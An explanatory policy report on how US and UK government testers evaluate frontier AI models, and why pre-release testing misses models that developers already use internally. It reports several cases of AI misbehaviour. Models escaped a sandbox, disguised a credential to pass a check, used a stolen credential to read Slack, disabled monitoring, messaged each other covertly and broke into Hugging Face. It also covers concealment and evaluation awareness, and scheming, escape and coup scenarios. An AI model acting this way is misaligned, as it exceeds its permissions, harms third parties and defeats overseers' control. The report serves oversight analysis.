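# Government testing and the frontier AI models that developers use internally

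## What government testing checks, and why internal use is a separate question

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom test many of these models, mostly shortly before release. The companies' staff often start using a new model earlier, for research, coding and automation, before the public knows about it. Developers have published promises about how they handle models during that period, but tests designed around release may not be able to confirm that they kept those promises.

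### From training to release

A developer trains a model on large amounts of text and other data, saving copies called snapshots, or checkpoints, along the way. Later rounds of training shape the model's behaviour, for instance by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. The developer then chooses a release candidate, which is the snapshot it intends to release or one close to it. Release, also called "external deployment", means making the model available to anyone outside the company, whether a few selected partners or the general public. Until then the model counts as unreleased, even if all the staff use it every day.

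That everyday work is called internal deployment, or internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes it from development, when a tool exists but does not yet do any real work. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, uses nearly the same definition. Its researchers looked for public evidence of internal deployment and found little. The clearest case they found, reported in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), was GPT-4. According to OpenAI's own statements, the company had the model available internally for six months before releasing it.

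It can be hard to say when internal use began. Kwon and Casper point out that staff may gradually go from experimenting with a model to relying on it routinely, with no single moment that anyone would recognise as deployment. A company also doesn't need to keep an internal model stable, as it would a product that customers depend on. Staff can continue to fine-tune it (train it further on narrower data, such as the company's own code), connect it to other systems or split it into several variants. An assessment made in January may therefore no longer describe the system accurately by March.

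Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are two examples. These policies commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as in helping someone make a biological weapon, that call for stronger safeguards. Some also contain internal-use commitments, which are statements about models before release or about their use inside the company.

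### The government testers and their evaluations

The American tester is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents about its testing predate this change and call it CAISI.

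The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The story also said that the centre's officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office and that the centre had stopped publishing its research, so people who want to rely on CAISI's results may be unable to read them.

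Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was set up in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to a note to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. In its first two years it evaluated more than 30 models and shared the results mainly within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It covers more than CAISI's stated focus. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence as well as cyber security, biology and chemistry.

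In a pre-release evaluation, the developer first gives the tester access to a version of the model. The terms come from a testing arrangement, which may be an agreement, an order or an established practice. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Removing refusals gives a better measure of ability, because a model that refuses to help with a cyber-attack reveals little about whether it could carry one out.

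The testers then set the model tasks. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with simulated cyber-attacks, and reported that it was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations from start to finish. Testers can also look for ways around a model's safeguards. They then share their findings with the developer. Under the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI has similarly helped companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems come into wide use.

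Government testers at CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Such an evaluation can show what a particular version of a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up under attack, but it does not by itself show which employees have been using the model, since when, with what permissions or under what supervision.

### One model in two settings

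Kwon and Casper compare internal and external deployment by how the company configures the system, what kind of access users have, and what they use it for. These can differ even for a single model, such as one that a developer uses both as a public chatbot and as a research agent that works on the company's code.

The chatbot and the research agent use the same underlying model, but their configurations can differ. The chatbot is trained to refuse harmful requests, and it has content filters and restrictions on use. For the research agent, the company may prefer a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, because its users are known employees and safeguards can get in the way of their work. The agent may also be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs on the company's servers, which the chatbot cannot do.

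Access also differs. A customer reaches the chatbot through an interface that the company meters and logs. An employee with the right permissions may be able to rewrite the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request), change its tools or connect it to other models. Kwon and Casper note that such an employee could make the system do harm, either deliberately or through careless instructions. Stix and colleagues add that the user may be another AI system, with or without a human overseeing the exchange.

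As for applications, the chatbot serves outside customers, while the agent might design experiments, analyse the results and write code for the model that will replace it. Developers have said openly that they want this. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that AI generated roughly 90% of the company's code and that its model Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". They also cite OpenAI's Sam Altman, who set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026.

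A government test of the chatbot would therefore leave much about the agent unknown. Giving testers a version without safeguards helps, since its configuration may be closer to what staff use. But that version would still lack the agent's permissions inside the company and the connections staff have made to other systems.

It is uncertain how closely actual practice matches this picture. Kwon and Casper rely largely on what companies have chosen to disclose. Stix and colleagues were more cautious, calling their own account of internal systems speculative and noting that no public evidence showed what permissions such systems had. The uncertainty comes partly from internal use itself. Once a company releases a model, users report problems, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors pay attention. An internal model gets none of this outside scrutiny, so outsiders learn what the company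 decides to tell them. This also weakens one of the ordinary incentives for care, because a company risks its reputation with customers when a released product fails but has less at stake when a flaw stays inside the company.

### How harm can arise before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argued that merely possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally can endanger people outside the company. The paper contrasted such models with cars and drugs, which companies test before release because the main risk falls on the people who will use them. Testing AI models shortly before release would be good timing if the only dangers came from customers. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted its own earlier work among the efforts that had concentrated on pre-release testing.

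METR described three routes to harm, the first of which is theft. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. The danger begins when the weights exist. A company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but stored weights can still be stolen. A government evaluation could indicate how much damage a thief might do with a given model, and so how well the developer ought to guard it. But running tasks on the model will not show whether the company's security meets that standard.

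METR also warned about misuse by insiders. Employees might use a powerful model for their own ends, for ideological or practical reasons, and METR doubted that society would want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use such systems. Its objection to pre-release testing here was mostly about timing, because a test that follows months of internal use cannot prevent misuse during those months. An earlier test would only partly help, because it would still measure the model and not the controls on the people using it.

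The remaining risk comes from the model itself. An AI agent pursuing goals that its developers did not intend might sabotage research, copy its own weights off the company's hardware or persuade people to help it. METR thought that this could happen even during training. In April 2026 AISI published an update on its work evaluating whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Such a test can reveal a tendency to misbehave, but it cannot detect misbehaviour that took place inside the company before the testers arrived.

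METR still called pre-release testing likely necessary, though insufficient on its own. It agreed that such tests can prevent many harms by outside users, such as cybercrime committed with a released model or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It also wanted earlier testing, at a minimum before widespread internal use, along with better security, closer monitoring and more disclosure.

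Stix and colleagues extended the argument with two scenarios that both depend on companies using AI to automate AI research. In the first, people lose control. A company uses its best model to build a better one, the better one takes over the job, and the cycle repeats. To illustrate the speed, they assumed that algorithms currently become three times as efficient each year and that using AI to do the research raises this to nine times. A year's progress would then take six months, since nine to the power of one-half is three. This doubles the speed of progress, although they describe it as a tripling. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold gain each year and would compress a year's progress into four months. Either way, staff would have less time to check each model before its successor replaced it.

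The scenario becomes more dangerous if one of these models is "scheming", meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model with authority over the research process could alter its own training, hide copies of itself or tamper with the systems that monitor it. Stix and colleagues suggest that this could start small. A model told to improve AI research might find that it gets results by working around a slow review. If training rewards the results, it also reinforces the evasion, and developers who are pleased with the progress may give the model more resources and autonomy.

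In the second scenario, a company, or a small group within it, gains a large lead through automated research and uses it to accumulate economic or political power. This could happen even if the model doesn't misbehave. Outsiders might ordinarily notice a company buying unusual amounts of computing hardware, but they wouldn't have that warning sign if the gains came mostly from better software. Stix and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest model and use it against an elected government. Such a coup would require very few people to cooperate, whereas a conventional one requires many, any of whom might refuse or talk.

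Both scenarios are hypothetical, and in April 2025 Stix and colleagues acknowledged that full automation of AI research was not yet feasible. When the UK government presented AISI's first trends report, it said that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Officials' concerns have since moved closer to METR's position. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, gives developers voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation, including cases where AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take.

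Safety frameworks can contain promises about internal use and unreleased models, and a government tester's current access may be enough to check some of these promises but not others. A tester with a suitable version of a model can examine a claim that the model falls below some capability threshold. A claim that only certain employees may use the model, or that the company monitors everything the model does, is about the company's conduct. In either case, the tester would first need to know that the model exists.

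## Finding out which models are in internal use before release

Outsiders learn about unreleased models mainly from what developers choose to publish, often for some other purpose. The most useful document is usually the system card, which comes out with a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. Companies also publish risk reports, blog posts, figures for investors and incident reports. Working out when a model's internal use began can take several of these documents, and sometimes all of them aren't enough.

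### What each kind of document reveals

Developers normally publish a system card at release, which is too late to alert anyone to earlier internal use, and a model that never leaves the company may never get one. Cards also differ in whether they disclose when internal use began. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the date staff received the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment that describes the safeguards but gives no starting date.

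A risk report covers a company's models together, along with the measures meant to keep them safe. Anthropic publishes these reports regularly, but not necessarily one for each model. The last report before the Mythos Preview card covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, so its readers would not have learned that a much stronger model was coming. Anthropic then published a separate risk report on Mythos Preview, which covers, among other dangers, the risk that the model could copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. Outsiders can examine the company's reasoning in such a report, but they depend on the company for the facts.

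Company posts can appear much earlier. Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. People knew that the model existed about two months before OpenAI described how it had misbehaved. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) discussed Astra on 7 August, almost four weeks before Astra was released. But a company posts about an internal model when it has a result to show or a danger to explain, so other internal models can go unmentioned.

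Securities filings are somewhat credible because a company that misleads its investors risks legal penalties. But investors mostly want to know about revenue, costs and risks, and a company that reports a figure for its overall AI use might not separate released models from unreleased ones.

Incident reports tend to give the most detail, though the first version may be misleading. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it attributed the attack partly to a "pre-release model". A week later it explained that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Someone who read only the first version might have expected the model to reach government testers eventually.

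The list of models can also be incomplete. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had described a combination of models "including" the two it mentioned, which left open whether others took part. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the magazine that the company had mentioned two models but had described "a combination of different models". OpenAI has said repeatedly that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), another internal model from Astra's family created an administrator credential for itself in a separate testing run. Both statements can be true, so anyone asking a developer about internal use would do better to ask about a whole family of models and its variants than about one product name.

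### Timelines for three models

The table lists the public dates for Mythos Preview, Astra and the research prototype, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. All dates are in 2026.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Internal Model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 24 February | Not public | Not public; training began in May or June |
| First government access | Not public | Not public; still a plan on 7 August | Not public, if there was any |
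| Limited release | 7 April | 3 September | None |
| General release | None; Anthropic decided against it | Promised for the days after 3 September | None; OpenAI never intended one |

Mythos Preview has the fullest record. During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable and worried that it might damage the company's systems. For the first time, before making an early version widely available to staff, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review to check whether the model behaved as its developers intended. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. Six weeks later, Anthropic released it to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic later released a new model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for trusted partners, but Mythos Preview stayed restricted.

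Government organisations were among the outside groups that tested Mythos Preview. The card doesn't name them or say when they got access, so they may have begun before the staff did, during those six weeks or near the end. They may also have tested a different version from the one the staff were using, since most of the evaluations in the card used the final snapshot and staff had started with an early version.

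The public record on Astra starts with OpenAI's concern that it might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model can reach this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In a post of 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out this level of ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates the conclusion to 7 August itself. The two dates are only a day apart, but they show that companies can be imprecise about when they made even an important decision.

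OpenAI was already running Astra internally by then, since its post announced that it was pausing those internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. The activities included training and evaluation, but the post doesn't make clear whether staff were also using Astra for ordinary work. The system card indicates that they were doing so before release. It says that experience from internal deployment shaped the safeguards for customers, and it mentions a period of restricted use before Astra became more widely available to staff as a coding agent. It gives no dates for either stage.

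OpenAI promised on 7 August to "work with relevant government agencies" on testing, which suggests that this testing had not begun. Britain's AISI had results in time for the system card on 3 September and noted that its testing time had been limited. Government access to Astra therefore probably began between those dates, but there is no public evidence of how that timing compared with the model's internal use.

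OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The public knows about Internal Model 1 only because of the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it, for research. No release was planned, so a government test could not be scheduled around a release date. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

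### How much work internal models do

Dates alone don't show how heavily a company relies on a model. Anthropic wrote in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often giving it more freedom to act and less frequent human contact than earlier models had. This means that supervision was becoming lighter before the model was released. But this description doesn't show how many people used the model or which systems it could reach.

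Dario Amodei's statement that AI generated roughly 90% of Anthropic's code suggests very heavy use, but the number depends on what the company counts. An engineer might rewrite half of a model's draft, or accept a thousand lines of routine tests without changing any. A company-wide percentage also can't show how much of the work came from unreleased models.

Measuring a model's contribution to research is harder still. In the first weeks of internal use, some of Anthropic's staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions, but those claims did not hold up on closer inspection, according to the passages of the card collected in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. The question matters because Anthropic has a threshold for models that speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached this threshold,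 although the model's abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend. After interviewing the people who had made the advances, the company attributed the extra gains to human researchers.

Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and it called staff reports on the model's strengths and weaknesses subjective and not necessarily reliable. It said the interviews, its most direct evidence, were what it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the research were sensitive. A government tester could measure how well Mythos Preview performs on research tasks, but it would need to see the research or talk to the researchers to check why Anthropic's models had improved.

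OpenAI came closer to testing a model on real internal work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol produce the final step of each. Another AI system simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor found serious misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one of those 34 runs, Astra was looking into duplicate notifications when it extracted a service's secret credential and used it to read Slack messages.

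These numbers don't measure how much OpenAI's staff used Astra. The tasks came from earlier work with several models, and OpenAI could include only those whose files and conversations it could reconstruct. The simulation was also imperfect, since Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Still, OpenAI considered the exercise more informative about internal risks than external ones. An outside tester could run a similar simulation only if OpenAI shared its private tasks.

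### Failures that appeared during internal use

The model behind the Erdős result could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited group inside the company access to it and monitored what it did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explained on 20 July that this internal use exposed behaviour the company's existing evaluations had missed. When the model ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

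On one occasion, staff told the model to post its results from a public programming challenge only to Slack. The model instead followed the challenge's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then made the submission. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the idea and later used it in record-setting entries. Outsiders were building on an unreleased model's work before OpenAI had explained where it came from. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and disguised a credential to get past an automated check.

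OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's training and added a monitor that tracks whole sessions instead of checking one action at a time. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Limited internal use resumed several weeks before the post appeared, so the public first heard of the problem after the model was already back in use.

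OpenAI's own evaluations didn't find these failures, and a short government test before release would probably have missed them too. A tester who let the model work for hours in an environment with weaknesses it could exploit would have had a reasonable chance of seeing the same persistence. But the model was still internal when OpenAI described it, so a test tied to release would have come after the misbehaviour. If OpenAI had fixed the problem by then, the test would have shown an improved model and no sign of the earlier misbehaviour.

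Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. In testing and early internal use, the model occasionally took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic found this itself and reported it with the limited release in April. It also admitted that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluations that put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and relying too much on monitoring the model's reasoning. Because the apparent concealment involved earlier versions, a test of the final snapshot could easily have missed it.

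### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got online, exchanged messages through a shared internal service and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the benchmark. Internal Model 1 did most of this, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part.

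OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company had earlier warnings. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation either. In early July the agents' activity caused the shared service to fail, and OpenAI's security team rebuilt it. The leaders handling that failure didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

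The agents entered Hugging Face's systems around 11 July. Its staff detected and stopped them, and the company announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity on its own systems on 19 July. Investigators linked the two the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI told Hugging Face roughly ten days after the intrusion. The public waited about eight weeks from the first observations in May.

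Two researchers from METR, which had warned about internal use before the incident, and one from Redwood Research later spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their account, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concentrated on 7–13 July. They reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Such access can establish what happened in a way that a new test of the model can't. But the researchers got it only after the attack, and they gave the earlier weeks less attention.

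A test of release candidates would not have included Internal Model 1, which was never a candidate. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol as a finished product might also have produced reassuring results. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, testers who examined Sol with those safeguards in place would have learned little about how it behaved in a research environment without them.

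Tests with reduced safeguards can reveal more. After the incident, OpenAI gave Sol some of ExploitGym's hardest problems and planted a tempting target in the surrounding system. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the target in about 55% of runs, while Astra never did. But when AISI tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident, the model took out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. AISI cautioned that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated, and that it was unclear how much this affected its actions.

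Government testers can therefore look for the tendency behind the break-in, at least in models they receive, and may find it where a company's test did not. But OpenAI and AISI each drew on real cases of misbehaviour to design these tests, and testers probably would not have thought to create quite the same conditions before those cases occurred. Even a well-designed test of Sol in June would not have shown that agents were already exchanging messages on OpenAI's systems.

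### The training pause

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for its results. The pause appears to have ended by then, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, and some smaller experiments remained on hold at the start of September. It used the time to strengthen its monitoring and isolate its research systems more securely.

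Accounts of the reason for the pause differ. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also pointed to Astra's possible Critical rating. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that the pause came after the break-in and was meant to harden the systems used for training. The break-in and the evaluation of Astra probably both contributed.

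Astra was unreleased throughout the pause, and OpenAI's own evaluations raised the concern about its abilities. A government test could have helped here, because testers can measure cyber capability if they receive a suitable version of the model. But they could not have learned from testing the model whether OpenAI had really stopped a training run, or which other runs had continued. They would have needed records from the company's computing systems, or someone on site, to find that out.

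CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on September 28 that OpenAI had decided against releasing another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a model protects customers from it, but staff may still be able to use it. Without a release, there may be no system card disclosing whether they do.

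## What the United States testing arrangements reach

United States government testers get access to models mainly through two arrangements. CAISI makes agreements with individual developers, and since August 2026 a White House framework has covered models with strong cyber capabilities. The government has published neither the agreements nor the framework, so outsiders have to rely on announcements, an executive order, news reports and the results of a lawsuit.

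### Five questions to ask of an arrangement

Five questions help to work out whether an arrangement could reach a model that a company's staff are already using.

1. What triggers access? If the trigger is a planned release, a model that the company never means to release may go untested.
2. Which model does the tester receive? It might be an early snapshot, the release candidate or the version that staff use, and its safeguards may be on or off.
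3. Which risks does the tester examine? A test of hacking ability can't confirm a company's claim about how much a model speeds up AI research.
4. Does the tester see the company's own systems? Logs, staff permissions and monitoring records show how people use a model. The model itself does not.
5. Is taking part compulsory? If it isn't, the company decides which models to submit and when.

The table gives the best answers available for the two American arrangements.

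| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Usually a coming public release; tests after release are also possible | A developer's request for a ruling, then a planned release to trusted partners |
| Model supplied | "Major new models", often with reduced safeguards | Closed models above a secret threshold, preferably close to release |
| Risks tested | National security, chiefly cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber capability under the order; perhaps more under the framework |
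| Company's own systems | No public sign of access | No public sign of access |
| Compulsory | No | No, although the government can designate a model without the developer's consent |

### CAISI's agreements

The first agreements date from August 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The announcement did not specify how long before release access would begin, so a company could hand over a model a week before launch or months earlier, while staff were still trying it out. The announcement also did not define "major", so an internal research prototype might not qualify.

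The institute and the companies planned to study how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. NIST said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda. Outsiders could not compare the old terms with the new ones.

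According to NIST, the agreements cover evaluation before a model is publicly available, assessment afterwards and "other research". Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. These provisions mostly concern what happens after a developer has supplied a model. NIST also mentioned information-sharing, but did not indicate that it includes records of how a company's staff use its models.

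Companies take part voluntarily. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed that neither AI firms nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI. A developer could probably withhold an internal model without breaking its agreement, unless the agreement is stricter than the announcements suggest.

Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported on 11 May that the Commerce Department had removed the details of the three new agreements from its website. The link to the announcement first led to an error message and then to CAISI's home page. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation.

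### Models that "remain unreleased"

CAISI's record is the main evidence that American testing is not limited to models about to be released. In the May announcement, NIST wrote that the centre's 40-plus evaluations included some on "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". CAISI had therefore tested models that the public still could not use at the time of the announcement. Some may have been weeks from release, and others may have had no release date.

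But an unreleased model that CAISI tests may not be in internal use. A developer might send CAISI a newly trained release candidate before giving it to staff. It might also submit a model that staff have never relied on for work, then abandon it after disappointing results.

"Unreleased" may also mean only that the general public lacks access. NIST's announcement is about testing models "before they are publicly available". By that standard, Claude Mythos Preview was unreleased in May 2026, although Anthropic's partners had been using it since 7 April. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported on 28 April that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute, had access to it, as did the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. Mythos Preview could well be one of the unreleased models that CAISI counted.

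This example supports both sides. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February, so a government tester did have access to a model in internal use. But by the time Axios reported that access, the model was also available outside the company. It is not public whether CAISI had access in March, when only staff and perhaps a few outside testers did.

The total of 40 also doesn't show how many unreleased models were tested. NIST gave no breakdown, and its wording allows the figure to include tests of models that were already on the market.

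CAISI may have tested models in internal use several times, and its unpublished agreements may provide for such tests. NIST wrote that the agreements had the flexibility needed to respond quickly to advances in AI, which could cover a request for an early snapshot of a model. But no publicly known term requires a developer to tell CAISI when staff start using a new model, or to hand the model over at that point.

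### The restrictions on CAISI's reports

CAISI's public reports on its model reviews might have shown which models it tested and when. In June 2026, however, administration officials told the centre to pause them while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd objected on 26 June in *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), asking the White House to let the centre continue its work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

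Some of the centre's work continued despite the pause. NIST's list of the centre's updates includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released after the restriction. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These assessments are useful, but they give the public no information about American companies' unreleased models.

Developers' own documents also provide little information about CAISI's testing. Transformer compared OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, and found that both list vulnerabilities discovered by Britain's AISI but none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately. Either way, there is almost no public information about whether CAISI examined a particular internal model.

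### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order that led to the pause. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a second way for the government to test models. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model is above the threshold, after consulting other officials.

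The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer then choose those partners together, such as operators of critical infrastructure who could use early access to strengthen their defences.

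The phrase "under development" is the most promising part for oversight of internal use, because a company could approach the NSA while its staff were already working with a model, or even before. The agency would need some evidence of the model's abilities to reach a decision, and the developer might provide early access or just send its own test results. The order doesn't specify which, and it doesn't require the developer to ask for a decision at all.

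The 30-day access period is narrower, since it counts back from a planned release. But that release is the one to trusted partners, which can come well before the public release. This makes a large difference for a model such as Mythos Preview, which never had a general release.

The threshold concerns only cyber capability. An internal model that greatly speeds up a company's AI research but is unremarkable at finding and exploiting software flaws could fall outside the order, even though it could matter a great deal under a safety framework that limits automated research. The two abilities may often go together, because both depend on skill with code. But an NSA finding that a model is below the cyber threshold would not show how much the model can speed up AI research.

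The order also doesn't give officials access to the company itself. It mentions protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which govern how the government handles a developer's model. The Congressional Research Service suggested that participating companies might be asked more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own attack tests. The answers could be valuable, but they would mostly concern how the company made and tested the model, not how its staff use it.

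Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. In comments reported by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued that a company can decline to hand over access but cannot opt out of the "covered" label, because the NSA applies it using a secret benchmark that the company can't contest.

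Koopman is right about the label, but his point is weaker for a model that nobody outside the company can use. The order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model. Without the developer's help, the agency would have to judge the model from what it could learn by other means, if it knew the model existed. The Congressional Research Service saw further gaps in coverage if major developers declined to participate, the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

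### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, and officials were talking to "many more" companies. The officials would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it.

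Some of its contents came out the next day, when officials went through the document with companies. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. This definition might extend beyond the order's focus on cyber capability, but it explicitly excludes open models. A developer that planned to publish a model's weights could therefore use the model internally for months without the framework applying.

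Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, instead of at an early stage. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what customers and attackers will soon have, since an early snapshot can differ a good deal from the finished product. It is a drawback for internal use, because staff may have been using a model for months before it is tested. The order itself allows early contact about models still under development.

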